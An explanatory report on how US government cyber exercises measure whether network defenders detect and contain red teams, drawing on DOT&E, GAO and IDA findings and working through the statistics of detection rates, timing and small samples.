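# How often defenders detect and contain red teams in US government cyber exercises

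## The exercises, the attackers and the defenders

The US government employs red teams to attack its own computer networks as an adversary would, so that the networks' owners can see what a real intruder could reach. In military exercises, a red team is called a cyber opposing force. These tests can show whether the red team gets in and whether the network defenders, the staff who monitor the network and respond to intrusions, notice. A detection result records whether anyone recognised the intrusion once the red team was inside.

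The public evidence comes from three settings. Combatant commands, the military headquarters responsible for a region such as the Pacific or a function such as transport, hold large exercises with red teams on the networks they use every day. The armed services test new weapon and information systems under realistic conditions, with red teams attacking the systems while troops use them. On the civilian side, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) tests federal agencies and some infrastructure operators.

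| Setting | Who runs the test | Who attacks | Who defends | Who reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combatant command exercise | The command runs the exercise; the Pentagon's test office (DOT&E) funds and oversees the cyber assessment | Military and defence-agency red teams | Local staff, regional providers, sometimes visiting protection teams | Assessors report to DOT&E, which reports to Congress |
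| Operational test of a weapon system | A service's test agency, under a plan that DOT&E approves | Military and defence-agency red teams | The unit using the system and the defenders of its networks | The test agency and DOT&E |
| Test of a civilian agency or infrastructure operator | CISA | CISA's red team | The organisation's own security staff | CISA, which publishes some results without naming the organisation |

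The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal bodies for Congress, has also reviewed the military's tests of weapon systems.

### DOT&E and the order from Congress

Most of the military evidence reaches the public through the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E). According to DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), the director advises the head of the Pentagon and reports independently to Congress on how weapon systems perform, a role that dates to 1983 legislation. That report uses the department's new name, the Department of War, while earlier ones use Department of Defense.

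DOT&E does its work on live networks under a separate order. In fiscal year 2003 (US fiscal years begin in October of the previous calendar year), Congress directed it to evaluate "information assurance", an older term for cybersecurity, with every combatant command and armed service each year, and to report on the state of the whole department. *Cybersecurity*, DOT&E's chapter on fiscal 2016, gives this history. The early assessments looked mainly at networks and placed extensive limits on the red teams. In 2011 Admiral Mullen, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, ordered all combatant commands to assess their critical missions under realistic cyberattack within three years. After that, the officers in charge of exercises expected a red team to take part, although the commands still did not treat cyber defence as a training objective.

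DOT&E now calls this work the Cyber Assessment Program, and its annual totals are much larger than the number of times defenders had a red team to find. DOT&E's *Cyber Assessment Program*, the chapter on fiscal 2021, counts 45 assessments. Only 12 examined the effect of attacks on missions during exercises, and six more were long-running red-team operations. The rest included physical security checks, tabletop discussions, studies of security software and assessments of the military's own offensive operations.

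### Who attacks and who keeps the record

The red teams come from inside the department. DOT&E's list of its cyber teams included the Air Force's 57th and 177th Information Aggressor Squadrons, the Army's 1st Information Operations Command, a Marine Corps red team and teams at the National Security Agency. The trade publication ExecutiveGov reported that a department instruction defines the red teams' scope and authorities and a process for validating their skills.

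A red team usually plays an opponent of a chosen level of skill. In fiscal 2014 the teams portrayed beginner and intermediate opponents, according to DOT&E's *FY14 Cybersecurity*. For more demanding roles, DOT&E has since added a pool of advanced operators from national laboratories, universities, industry and government red teams.

Separate operational test agencies assess the exercises. The Army, Navy, Air Force and Marine Corps each have one, and a fifth, the Joint Interoperability Test Command, serves the defence agencies. In fiscal 2014, for example, the joint test command assessed Transportation Command's exercise Turbo Challenge, while the Army's agency assessed US Cyber Command's exercise Cyber Flag. The assessors depend on the red teams for much of their information, because only a red team knows everything it did. DOT&E's *FY15 Cybersecurity* describes an almost non-stop pace of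 events that made it hard for the red teams to supply complete data and reports.

In 2015, DOT&E used "blue team" to mean penetration testers and other teams that assess a network's security, whereas in the private sector the term normally means the defending side. DOT&E called the defenders "network defenders" or, later, "cyber defenders".

### The layers of military defence

Several groups defend a military network, and the department numbers them in tiers from the top down. Tier 3 is the local staff, who run the network of one headquarters or base, install its patches and read its logs.

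Tier 2 consists of regional or service-wide centres, which DOT&E's reports call computer network defence service providers or, in later years, cybersecurity service providers. They watch many networks at once and help local staff detect and respond to intruders. DOT&E explained that most systems rely on their host network for protection, and that the service provider usually carries out most of the key defensive tasks. A test of local staff alone therefore leaves out much of the real defence. Tier 2 providers took part in half of the exercises that DOT&E assessed in fiscal 2014, an improvement on earlier years.

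Tier 1 covers the whole department. It includes US Cyber Command and, beneath it, a joint headquarters that directs the defence of the department's information networks. Both work with DOT&E and the Joint Staff on assessments of combatant commands, according to DOT&E's fiscal 2022 chapter, *Cyber Assessment Program (CAP)*.

Cyber Protection Teams are outside this hierarchy. They make up 68 of the 133 teams in the Cyber Mission Force, which Cyber Command created in 2013, and a command can call them in to help defend a network. They may work beside a local "hunt team", whose members search for intruders without waiting for an alarm. In a training course that DOT&E ran with Cyber Command in 2015, members of protection teams learned four separate jobs (harden, monitor, coordinate and pursue), then formed 15-person quick-reaction teams to face a live attacker.

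The first person to notice an intrusion may not belong to any of these groups. In its chapter on fiscal 2022, DOT&E counted weapon-system operators and mission commanders among the cyber defenders, provided they have the training to respond to an attack. An operator who sees a symbol move wrongly on a map display may detect the red team before any analyst does. When a report says that "defenders" detected an intrusion, it helps to know which of these people did so and whether the others were taking part.

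### One exercise from beginning to end

To begin preparations, the command and DOT&E sign a multiyear plan that lists the missions the command considers most important and when the assessors will examine them under cyberattack. Smaller events may come before the major exercise, such as discussions of contingency plans with the command's leaders, and rehearsed attacks that help defenders tune their sensors. DOT&E calls the whole series, which ends with the major exercise, a Cyber Readiness Campaign. Specialists from the Defense Intelligence Agency assess the adversary that the red team will portray and write the cyber part of the scenario.

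The red team then needs ground rules, also called rules of engagement, which authorize it to operate on particular networks and limit what it may do there. For a long time each event, network and red team needed its own set, and DOT&E complained that the paperwork was delaying tests and exercises.

A few insiders, usually called trusted agents, know about the operation and can stop the red team if it endangers a real system. When a defender reports an intruder, the trusted agents can also find out whether it is the red team or a genuine adversary. They should not reveal to the defenders being tested where the red team is.

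In fiscal 2014 red teams got in mainly through vulnerable web services and phishing, emails that trick a user into opening a link or giving up a password. Once inside a network, a red team collects passwords and other credentials, uses them to log in to more machines, and looks for an account with wider privileges. One default or weak password can be enough, particularly if it belongs to an administrator. Much of this needs no malware, because the team can use native tools, the administrative software already on the network.

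Defenders may detect the red team during an attack, by recognising the signature of a known exploit or noticing unusual activity in their logs, or afterwards, by seeing the damage. Local staff and the regional provider then try to find every machine the red team controls and shut the team out, while the command carries on with its mission.

Showing how the intrusion affects that mission takes some staging. In fiscal 2014, exercise authorities permitted the theft of operational information more often than any other activity, but stolen plans matter in an exercise only if the opposing side is allowed to act on them. DOT&E's *Cyber Assessment Program (CAP)*, the chapter on fiscal 2023, describes how specialists attached to the opposing force therefore help translate a cyber effect into a military one for the exercise control group, the officers who steer the scenario. Where the controllers do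 not allow an effect to play out, DOT&E estimates how likely and how severe it would have been from the access the red team had gained. So although the intrusion itself took place, some of the reported mission damage is the assessors' judgement.

Afterwards the red team meets the defenders and shows them the signs of its activity that they could have seen. Since fiscal 2014, a team sponsored by DOT&E has also advised the command on its weaknesses in a "fix" phase outside the formal assessment, and later events test whether the repairs hold. DOT&E prepares a classified report on each command or service assessment. Its public annual report to Congress covers a year of exercises in a few pages and seldom gives figures for a single command.

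### Tests of weapon systems

The second setting covers more than its name suggests. The 33 operational tests that DOT&E listed for fiscal 2015 included tests of the F-35 fighter and the Littoral Combat Ship, as well as the Army's personnel and pay system and a plant for destroying chemical weapons. Procedures that DOT&E issued in August 2014 divide the cyber part of such a test into two phases.

In a cooperative vulnerability and penetration assessment, testers openly search the system for weaknesses with help from the manager responsible for it. In an adversarial assessment, a red team attacks while a unit uses the system for its mission and the local and higher-level defenders try to protect it, so only this type tests detection.

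The cooperative phase is meant to give the programme time to fix what the testers find before the red team arrives. In fiscal 2014, some programmes had planned too little time for both the repairs and the adversarial phase. In a more recent case, the Air Force's test agency completed two adversarial assessments of the KC-46A, the service's new tanker aircraft, in December 2024, more than five years after operational testing had begun.

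### Persistent cyber operations

A red team gets a week or two in an exercise or test, while an intelligence service can take far longer. DOT&E therefore began keeping red teams at work on military networks for months, outside any single exercise. It first called this approach the persistent cyber opposing force and now calls it persistent cyber operations. The teams needed standing ground rules instead of a new set for each event, and the leaders of Strategic Command, Cyber Command and Pacific Command approved the first standing rules in fiscal 2014.

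With the extra time, the red team can study a network slowly and quietly, find ways in that a hurried team would miss, and then raise its privileges and move between machines until it can cause an effect when it chooses. It can also report a weakness without waiting for an exercise to end. In fiscal 2015 a persistent team found an important vulnerability in networks supporting Pacific Command, gave the network managers the technical details, worked with them on a solution and later verified that it worked.

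DOT&E funded persistent operations at six commands and services in fiscal 2021, but had so few planners and operators that it described them as more "part-time" than persistent. In fiscal 2022 it switched from planning them by geographic area to planning them around selected missions, which can span several commands. A year later, three red teams spent about six months on the networks of several headquarters and their subordinate units, in support of the linked exercises Pacific Sentry 2023 and Turbo Challenge 2023. The commands set the objectives, and real intelligence determined the specific targets. Congress called for a report on the method in the defence act for fiscal 2023, and DOT&E completed the report in January 2024.

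DOT&E reported that in fiscal 2023 persistent teams also handed their network access to the red teams that play the opposing force in exercises. Those red teams can then start inside the network. Defenders may still detect them moving through it, but the first break-in happened earlier, perhaps by months, and results that cover only the exercise period don't show whether anyone noticed it at the time.

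## How detection and response are counted

Detection and response figures depend on whether they include the first break-in, what counts as noticing an intruder, what counts as containment, when timing starts, and whether analysts count single actions, whole intrusions or whole exercises. Analysts who choose differently can get very different figures from the same exercise.

### What counts as a detection

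A computer may log a red team's action. Security software compares the log entry with its rules and may raise an alert. An analyst may read the alert, conclude that someone has broken in, and report the intrusion to a regional centre or a commander. Some actions don't reach the next step, because nobody reads the log or because the analyst mistakes the alert for a technical fault, so a detection rate based on log entries will usually be higher than one based on reports from the same exercise.

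When judging defenders, it is useful to count a detection only when a person realises that an intruder is in the network. DOT&E credited one local hunt team with detecting a red team through its log reviews, but a log entry that nobody has read would not count. Automatic blocking would not count either if security software deletes a malicious file and nobody looks further, because nobody has learned that an intruder is present.

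To detect an attack, defenders must also recognize that an intruder caused what they see. If an attack freezes a user's display and the help desk simply restarts the machine and closes the case, nobody has detected an intrusion, even though the user reported the problem. Defenders can also report intruders who do not exist. A team that raises alarms often enough will eventually raise one during a real attack, so a report should count as a detection only if it matches something the red team did.

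### What DOT&E requires testers to record

*Procedures for Operational Test and Evaluation of Cybersecurity in Acquisition Programs* (2014), a DOT&E memo to the heads of the test agencies, lists the basic data for tests of weapon and information systems. It sets the following minimum for an adversarial assessment.

| Heading | What testers record |
|---|---|
| Protect | Each red-team activity: the technique, starting position, target, objective, difficulty, duration and success or failure |
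| Detect | The time defenders took to detect each intrusion, escalation of privilege or exploitation, and the means of detection |
| React | Each defensive activity, its duration and its success or failure; who responded and how; the time taken to mitigate each detected event |
| Restore | The time taken to restore mission capabilities after each degradation |
| Mission effects | The loss in measured performance or, where testers cannot measure it, an expert rating of minor, major or severe |

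One break-in can produce several detection times, because the red team may enter, raise its privileges and exploit a system as separate events. DOT&E gives an alert from an intrusion detection system as an example of a means of detection. The memo does not specify how sure a defender must be before a detection time is recorded, and its minimum list does not include false alarms.

Testers examine logging separately, in the cooperative phase. They check whether the logs record enough to establish the nature, time, place, source and outcome of a malicious event. They also check whether staff review the logs promptly and pass their findings to the defenders. A red team that behaves like an ordinary user can still go unnoticed on a system that passes both checks.

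The memo also allows "white cards", which stand for simulated events. Testers use them when a system is too fragile or too important for a real attack, or when the red team cannot get in but the testers still want to see how the unit reacts. They record when they issue each card. The reaction may be worth measuring, but these events should not count toward a detection rate because the defenders did not find them themselves.

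In April 2018 DOT&E replaced the memo with its revised *Procedures* (2018), which also incorporated the rules for certifying red teams and other separate guidance. DOT&E's *Cybersecurity OT&E* (2018), issued the following month, advises test planners on how to apply the revision. Outside defenders, including those who defend the networks to which the system connects, should take part in the adversarial assessment in the same roles they would have in service. Planners must state which of the required data each event will supply, and the full set may come from several events. If the detection times come from one event and the mission effects from another, the testers may never have followed a single intrusion from entry to outcome.

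### Actions, intrusions and exercises

The denominator of a detection rate can be the red team's actions, its intrusions or the exercises in which it took part. An invented example shows how far apart these can be. Suppose that defenders have a 5% chance of noticing any single action, and that an intrusion takes 40 actions. The chance that they notice at least one of them is

1 − (1 − p)^n = 1 − 0.95^40 ≈ 87%

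where p is the chance of noticing one action and n is the number of actions. These defenders miss 95% of what the red team does and still catch 87% of its intrusions. Against a team that needed only 10 actions, they would catch 40%.

The formula assumes that every action has the same chance of being noticed, that the outcomes are independent, and that noticing one action is enough to recognise the intrusion. Independence is the assumption most likely to fail. A sensor that cannot detect one use of a stolen password probably cannot detect the next 39 either. In the extreme case, defenders notice everything that one red team in 20 does and nothing that the other 19 do. If all the teams take the same number of actions, defenders still notice 5% of actions, but they detect only 5% of intrusions.

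The detection rate can also rise when an analyst counts exercises instead of intrusions. If each exercise contains five independent intrusions and the defenders have a 30% chance of catching each one, they will catch at least one in 83% of exercises (1 − 0.7^5). An official could truthfully report that defenders detected the red team in most exercises, although 70% of the intrusions went unnoticed.

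Real attacks raise the same difficulty. GAO's *Information Security* (1996) reports that two hackers made more than 150 intrusions into Rome Laboratory, an Air Force research centre, in March and April 1994. An analyst could count these as more than 150 intrusions or as one campaign. GAO also reports that defenders at the Army's White Sands Missile Range noticed an intruder's second and third entries but apparently not the first, which could be counted as detecting one intruder out of one or two entries out of three.

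Analysts of the combatant command exercises use a unit called the "attack thread", which is larger than a single action but smaller than a whole exercise. The nonprofit Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA) studies the exercise data for DOT&E. In IDA's *Challenges in Cyberspace*, Allison Goodman describes a thread as the chain of red-team steps from the intrusion to either a mission effect or detection. Her colleagues Vikram Kulkarni and Shawn Whetstone, in the same collection, end the thread when the red team achieves its effect or the defenders stop it. The two definitions differ when defenders see a red team but fail to stop it. In one of Goodman's examples, a user notices that someone has changed the takeoff times of aircraft, so the defenders detect the thread only after the red team has altered the data.

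Kulkarni and Whetstone give each thread a yes or a no for detection and two further numbers. One is the share of the red team's accesses that it made without presenting a password or other credential. The other is the share of its actions that used foreign tools, meaning software that the network's owners had not authorised. In their sample thread, two of five accesses were unauthenticated (40%) and three of ten actions used foreign tools (30%). They then fit a logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes. With a term for the combined effect of the two measures, its usual form is

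ln(P / (1 − P)) = β0 + β1(x − x̄) + β2(y − ȳ) + β3(x − x̄)(y − ȳ)

where P is the chance of detection, x and y are the two shares, x̄ and ȳ are their averages over all threads, and statistical software estimates the four constants from the data. The model treats threads as independent, although threads from one exercise face the same defenders and sensors.

The model is useful when a red team changes its habits, because the overall detection rate can then fall even as defenders improve. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that defenders catch 60% of noisy intrusions and 10% of quiet ones, and that the red team carries out equal numbers of each. The overall rate is 35%. The next year the defenders improve to 70% and 15%, but nine in ten of the red team's intrusions are quiet, so the overall rate falls to about 21%.

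To compare years fairly, IDA averages the modelled chance of detection over a fixed mix of attacks:

P(detect) = ∬ P(detect | x, y) p(x, y) dx dy

The function p(x, y) describes how often an attacker works at each combination of x and y. In the simplest version, every combination is equally likely, so p(x, y) = 1. Kulkarni and Whetstone used that version for the exercises of fiscal 2014 to 2016 and found a rising chance of detection, though the values remain classified. The assumption is convenient but unrealistic, since a skilled attacker will prefer combinations where detection is less likely. They therefore suggest that an analyst could build p(x, y) from intelligence about a particular adversary. The result would then be more specific to that adversary and less informative about defence in general.

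### When the clock starts and stops

Time to detect runs from the red team's first access until defenders recognise an intrusion. DOT&E's 2014 measure is broader, because it gives a time for each event. If a red team gets in on day 0, gains administrator privileges on day 6 and is noticed on day 7, defenders have taken seven days to detect the intrusion and one day to detect the escalation of privilege. If they remove the last of its access on day 12, the red team's dwell time is 12 days. All three figures are correct, so a summary that gives only one should specify which.

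Inherited access widens the gap. If a persistent team broke in 90 days before the exercise, and defenders noticed the team that inherited its access on the third day, the time to detect is either 3 days or 93, depending on whether the count starts at the exercise or the original break-in. In a real attack, even the starting time may be uncertain. GAO could say only that the Air Force did not know about the attack on Rome Laboratory for at least three days. Some official statements give no figure, as when DOT&E wrote that red teams operate undetected "for extended periods of time".

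The largest error comes from intrusions that nobody has noticed when the test ends. Their time to detect is known only to be longer than the test. Statisticians call such observations censored. Leaving them out makes the average time to detect too short, because it then covers only the intrusions that defenders detected.

Take 12 invented intrusions in a ten-day test. Defenders catch four of them, after 1, 2, 3 and 6 days, and the other eight run unnoticed for the full 10 days. The mean among the four is 3 days. An estimate that uses all 12 divides the total time during which intrusions ran undetected by the number of detections:

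mean time to detect = (1 + 2 + 3 + 6 + 8 × 10) / 4 = 92 / 4 = 23 days

This formula assumes that defenders have the same chance of catching any undetected intrusion on any given day. It also assumes that the test ended for reasons unrelated to detection. If the controllers had stopped it because the defenders were about to find the red team, the estimated time to detection would be too long.

A mean time to detect of 23 days fits the test better than a mean of 3 days. If defenders detect intrusions at a constant rate, the share they catch within t days is 1 − e^(−t/m), where m is the mean time to detect. They would therefore catch 35% within ten days if the mean were 23 days, and 96% if it were 3 days. In the test, they caught four of 12, or 33%.

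The estimate of 23 days is still very rough because it is based on only four detections. Treating the number of detections as a Poisson count, the usual model for events that occur at a constant rate, gives a 95% interval of about 9 to 84 days. A constant rate is also doubtful, because all four detections came in the first six days. Perhaps four intrusions were easy to see and the other eight almost invisible, so another two weeks would bring few new detections. Without any assumption about the rate, the data show only that defenders caught a third of the intrusions within ten days and that the median time to detect was longer than the test.

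### What counts as containment

Containment means stopping an intruder from spreading, keeping access or removing data. An intruder may lose one of these abilities and keep the others. In Goodman's example of the altered takeoff times, the defenders traced the network address behind the change and blocked it. That would stop a red team with only one way in, but a team with a second foothold could continue from another address.

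The word "response" covers even more. DOT&E lists containment, quarantine and reporting as examples of responses, so defenders who only told a superior count as having responded. Restoring service is also separate, since a unit can reload a damaged database from a backup and resume its mission while the intruder who damaged it is still in the network.

Testers measure the time to mitigate only for events that defenders detected. Any average of those times, like any containment rate that uses the same events, therefore leaves out the intrusions that went best for the red team. To get the share of all intrusions that defenders contained, an analyst multiplies two rates:

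share contained = share detected × share of detected intrusions contained

If defenders detect 20% of intrusions and contain 90% of those, they contain 18% of the total. This calculation assumes that defenders contain only intrusions they have detected. That is nearly always reasonable, although a routine password change may shut out an undetected intruder.

When defenders contain a red team matters as much as whether they do. If a red team copies a file in an hour and the defenders take a day to remove the team, the intrusion is still recorded as detected and contained. For stolen information, the useful comparison is between when the defenders contained the intrusion and when the data left the network.

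### The test attacks of the 1990s

The most complete public count of detection and reporting, and one of the oldest, is in a GAO report of May 1996. In 1992 the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which helped to protect the Defense Department's computers, began trying to break into computers at military sites over the internet. By the time GAO reviewed the programme, DISA had carried out 38,000 attacks and gained access in 65% of them, or about 24,700. The target organisations detected 988 of the successful attacks and reported 267 of those to DISA.

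| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks that the target detected | 988 / 24,700 | 4% |
| Detected attacks that the target reported | 267 / 988 | 27% |
| Successful attacks that the target detected and reported | 267 / 24,700 | 1.1%, or 1 in 93 |
| All attacks that succeeded and that the target detected and reported | 267 / 38,000 | 0.7%, or 1 in 142 |

GAO's report mixes these measures. Its main text gives about 1 in 150 as the share of *successful* attacks that drew an active defensive response, but the figures produce roughly that ratio only when the 13,300 or so failed attacks are also counted. The executive summary applies 1 in 150 to all attacks, which fits the figures, while the abstract gives 1 in 500.

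The last of these ratios may have a different origin. GAO also cites a DISA estimate of 250,000 attacks on the department in 1995, when military installations officially reported 559. That is one report for every 447 attacks, which someone could have rounded to 1 in 500. GAO says the estimate is based on the test programme, but it does not follow directly from the test results. If installations had reported 1 in 142 real attacks, 559 reports would imply about 80,000 attacks. Either calculation would assume that real attackers were as easy to notice as DISA's testers.

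GAO changed the measures again in a summary of testimony it gave on the day it published the report. It wrote that hackers succeed 65% of the time, although that figure describes DISA's own staff. It also changed the 250,000 attacks to as many as 250,000 computer systems under attack.

Detection and reporting were different measures in these tests. DISA knew of 721 successful attacks that the targets had noticed but not reported, so a count based only on incoming reports would have missed nearly three-quarters of the detections. A site that filed no report may still have responded, since its staff could have closed the hole without telling anyone. Department policies then set no common standard for internal reporting. GAO recommended that the department make such reporting mandatory, and a Joint Chiefs instruction of August 1997 did so, according to GAO's later record of the recommendation.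 A higher reporting rate after that date could reflect the new rule as much as better detection.

With so many attacks, chance explains very little of the 4%. If the attacks were independent, the margin of error would be about a quarter of a percentage point. But results within a site were probably far from independent, because an administrator who never read the logs would miss every attack on that site. The detection rate also depended on which sites were tested. The Air Force ran similar tests and detected more of the attacks, which defence officials attributed to its larger and more experienced emergency response team.

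### What a handful of tests can show

Later tests with skilled red teams are far fewer, and small samples leave wide limits even when every result is the same. Suppose that red teams carry out five independent intrusions and defenders detect none. The highest detection rate that remains plausible is the one at which five misses in a row would still happen 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^5 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/5) ≈ 45%

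This is a one-sided 95% upper bound, and it assumes that the five intrusions are independent and equally likely to be detected. Five misses are therefore compatible with a true detection rate of 40%. By the same reasoning, five detections out of five would show only that the true rate is at least 55%. Testers would need 59 detections in a row to show with the same confidence that defenders catch at least 95% of intrusions.

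When defenders detect some intrusions and miss others, the exact binomial method gives the confidence limits. In the earlier example of four detections in 12 intrusions, the observed rate is 33% and the two-sided 95% confidence interval runs from about 10% to 65%. A rise from four detections to six in the next test could easily be due to chance.

Times to detect have a similar bound. If five intrusions each run for ten days and defenders notice none, the estimate used for the 12 intrusions fails, because it would divide 50 days by zero. The analyst can still calculate a lower bound on the mean:

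50 / −ln(0.05) ≈ 17 days

The bound has 95% confidence and again requires a constant rate of detection.

All these calculations need a count of independent intrusions, but public summaries often count events instead. DOT&E based its 2019 summary on nearly 40 assessments with commands and services and more than 60 cybersecurity tests of systems. If 40 independent intrusions had all gone unnoticed, the upper bound on the detection rate would be 7%, but the same calculation can't be made from 40 assessments, because one assessment may include several intrusions and another none. If the same analysts are watching the same sensors, five intrusions into one headquarters in the same week are closer to one test than to five.

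## Detection in combatant command exercises

In its public chapters on fiscal 2014 to 2023, DOT&E described detection in combatant command exercises with phrases such as low rates, very few instances and an improved probability. It did not give the share of intrusions that defenders detected or the average time to detect them. The wording still indicates whether detection was rising and, in a few places, roughly how common it was, provided the reader keeps track of what each phrase refers to.

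### Early exercises and the 2014 baseline

In the best-known early exercise, Eligible Receiver 97, a National Security Agency red team attacked Defense Department networks, including some at Pacific Command, without warning the defenders. One exercise is not enough to calculate a detection rate, and this one took place in June 1997, more than five years before Congress ordered the annual assessments.

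Those assessments took time to build up. In its fiscal 2004 report, DOT&E said the National Security Agency and the services' information warfare centres were still refining a programme to train and certify more red teams. The trend analyses that DOT&E later described all start with the exercises of fiscal 2014, so that year is the natural baseline.

| Fiscal year | Assessments | Exercises or nearest equivalent | DOT&E's public finding on detection |
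|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 15 or 16 | 9 | Local defenders began a detection and response in over half of the assessments |
| 2015 | 13 | 10 | Defenders had low detection rates for red-team activities |
| 2016 | 12 | 10 | Red teams of moderate skill or below routinely stayed undetected for extended periods |
| 2017 | 12 | 12 | The chance of detection had improved over three years, starting in fiscal 2014 |
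| 2018 | 54 | 29 | Defenders became better at detecting red teams between fiscal 2014 and 2017 |
| 2019 | 38, plus 6 persistent operations | 12 | Rapid detection and effective response followed an attack in very few instances |
| 2020 | 27, plus 6 persistent operations | 9 | None |
| 2021 | 45 | 12 | An intruder's movement inside a network is especially hard to detect |
| 2022 | 49 | 13 | None, but at two or more commands red teams could not get in or could not move around |
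| 2023 | 50 | 15 | Several commands had become better at rapid detection and response |

The total jumps from 12 in fiscal 2017 to 54 in fiscal 2018, mainly because DOT&E began listing the separate events within each campaign instead of the campaign as a whole. Many of the listed events could not test detection. The 50 for fiscal 2023, for example, include six checks of physical security and three reviews of how commands plan their own cyberattacks.

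The third column is a better guide to how often defenders had a red team to find. For fiscal 2014 to 2016, it counts exercises; for 2017, campaigns tied to an exercise; and for 2020, the major exercises that DOT&E named. For the other years, it counts events in which assessors examined how cyberattacks affected a mission.

Even these counts can overstate the number of independent tests. In fiscal 2016, DOT&E listed the exercise Jackal Stone twice, once under European Command and once under Special Operations Command. In fiscal 2018, according to DOT&E, one red team's access to a command's network allowed a second red team to attack a different command. Those two results are connected, because the second attack might not have happened if defenders at the first command had caught the first team early.

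### Fiscal 2014 to 2016

In fiscal 2014, some defenders found the red team by reviewing logs of network and sensor activity. DOT&E reported that local staff began this kind of detection and response, and coordinated it with the regional centre, in over half of the assessments. That is at least eight of 15 assessments, the total in the body of the chapter, or nine of 16, the total in its summary.

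The 15 assessments included three Pacific Command events on physical security, network hygiene and knowledge management, which may have had no intruder to find. If so, local defenders detected and responded to a red team in at least eight (two-thirds) of the other 12.

This sounds like a good result, but it could hide a low detection rate per intrusion. If each assessment contained five independent intrusions, defenders who caught only 13% of them would still catch at least one in half of the assessments:

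1 − (1 − 0.13)^5 ≈ 50%

If each assessment included ten intrusions, a detection rate of 7% would be enough to make DOT&E's statement true. DOT&E did not publish the number of intrusions, so nobody can calculate the real rate from its statement.

In another respect, the 2014 figure may be too low. It counts only assessments in which local defenders detected the red team, responded and coordinated with the regional centre. It would exclude assessments in which the regional centre noticed the intruder first or local staff noticed but did not respond. Some defenders also noticed the red team before it got in, because users had become better at recognising and reporting phishing emails. A detection rate based on successful intrusions would omit those cases.

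According to DOT&E, that year's defenders generally performed poorly against dedicated red-team attacks, even though the networks complied with more than 85% of the relevant security standards. Transportation Command mounted a quick and effective defence in Turbo Challenge, which DOT&E called "one of the few times" a command had done so against an opponent of intermediate skill.

For fiscal 2015, DOT&E assessed eight combatant command exercises, two service exercises and three operational sites. It concluded that defenders in the exercises "continue to demonstrate low detection rates" of red-team activities. The word "continue" implies that detection rates were also low in earlier years, including 2014, when defenders responded in over half of the assessments.

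The two findings are compatible because one is a count of assessments and the other a count of activities. In one fiscal 2015 exercise, an operator noticed an unusual change on a display of the military situation. The operator reported the change, corrected the errors and alerted the network defenders, who thwarted the attack. That exercise would count as a successful detection even if the defenders had missed every earlier step of the attack.

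DOT&E advised the department to "assume breach", as Microsoft had recently done with its own systems. Defenders would then plan as if an intruder were already inside and concentrate on finding and stopping the intrusion.

DOT&E graded the opponents that its red teams played as nascent, limited, moderate or advanced. It reported that in fiscal 2016, teams playing a moderate or weaker opponent could routinely get into military networks and operate undetected for extended periods, so the defenders' failure to notice them cannot be attributed to exceptional attackers.

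DOT&E did not say how long an "extended period" was. Most exercises and tests last one or two weeks, which limits how long a red team can stay undetected during them. By 2016, persistent red teams were also working on the networks of Pacific Command and Northern Command, where they could remain for months. The phrase could therefore refer to a few days in an exercise or to a much longer stay by a persistent team.

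In the same chapter, DOT&E reported that some networks had recently defended themselves effectively against red teams with limited capabilities, which it had not seen before. Networks with current patches and correct settings could usually withstand such teams. This is mostly evidence of better prevention rather than better detection. DOT&E also reported several instances in which Cyber Protection Teams and hunt teams, working together, detected and responded to red teams well, but many other protection teams were slow to deploy and offered little help once they arrived.

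### The first claims of improvement

In fiscal 2017 DOT&E reported for the first time in this series that detection had improved. It said defenders had become more likely to detect a red team over the three years starting in fiscal 2014, and were noticing attacks they would previously have missed. But red teams that got into a network could still frequently move around it undetected.

The study by Kulkarni and Whetstone at IDA found the same trend over the same three years, but it probably uses the same records, so it should not count as separate confirmation. It still makes the claim more credible because it held the mix of attacks fixed, which makes it unlikely that the rise came only from red teams using more conspicuous tools or entry methods. It doesn't correct for other changes, such as which commands took part.

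Network size also helps explain how detection could improve while red teams continued to move undetected. The successful defences DOT&E saw were on small networks, such as those of combatant command headquarters, which may have only a few hundred users. Red teams found it easy to remain undetected on large networks, and DOT&E gave the example of the Air Force's main network, which had about 800,000 users.

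Exercises tend to test the Defense Department's smaller networks. In its chapter on fiscal 2016, DOT&E noted that most of the fielded systems it examined during exercises were headquarters command and control systems. Improvements in the exercise data may therefore be less representative of the department's largest networks than of its headquarters.

In its chapter on fiscal 2018, DOT&E reported that a later classified analysis had found defenders became better at detecting red-team activity between fiscal 2014 and 2017. The earlier claim covered three of those four years, so this finding extends it but does not independently check it. The analysis also found that defenders needed to process reported incidents faster and more accurately, which means they received some warnings but took too long to deal with them or misjudged them.

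In fiscal 2018, too, red teams struggled in a growing number of cases to get into networks or keep the access they had. The Army's Threat Systems Management Office, whose red team took part in more than 200 events that year, increasingly needed more time to reach its objectives. DOT&E attributed this partly to better defences and partly to a lack of time to prepare.

These difficulties are weak evidence of better detection. A patched server can keep a red team out even if nobody notices the attempt. Within 60 days, staff at one major command fixed every vulnerability that the assessors had found. Those fixes would make the next intrusion harder but not necessarily easier to detect.

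### Fiscal 2019 and the question of whether detection improved

The chapter on fiscal 2019 seems to contradict the previous two. In it, DOT&E wrote that it had observed "very few instances" in which defenders quickly detected a penetration or disruption and responded effectively, and that this was consistent with its reports from earlier years. If detection had been improving since 2014, one might expect such instances to have become more common.

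They may have done so and still been very few. The 2019 statement sets three conditions: defenders must notice the attack, notice it quickly and then respond effectively. The earlier statements concern only whether defenders noticed the attack. Suppose, as an invented example, that defenders detected 10% of intrusions in 2014 and 30% in 2019, and that in both years a third of the detections were rapid and half of those led to an effective response. Defenders would then have met all three conditions in about 1.7% of intrusions in 2014 and 5% in 2019.

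| | 2014 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusions detected | 10% | 30% |
| Detected rapidly | 3.3% | 10% |
| Detected rapidly, with an effective response | 1.7% | 5% |
| Expected number of such successes in 40 intrusions | 0.7 | 2 |

Detection triples in this example, but an assessor would see very few complete successes in either year. Given the 2019 statement, if defenders were detecting most intrusions by then, most of those detections must have been slow or led to an ineffective response.

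DOT&E came closest to publishing a figure for time to detect when it explained why it had seen so few recoveries from attacks in fiscal 2019. One reason was that detection and recovery took too long to be useful in wartime and longer than the exercise or test itself. In other cases DOT&E called the timelines "nonexistent", which presumably means that detection or recovery never happened. DOT&E did not separate detection from recovery, so some defenders may have noticed the red team quickly and then taken weeks to restore their systems.

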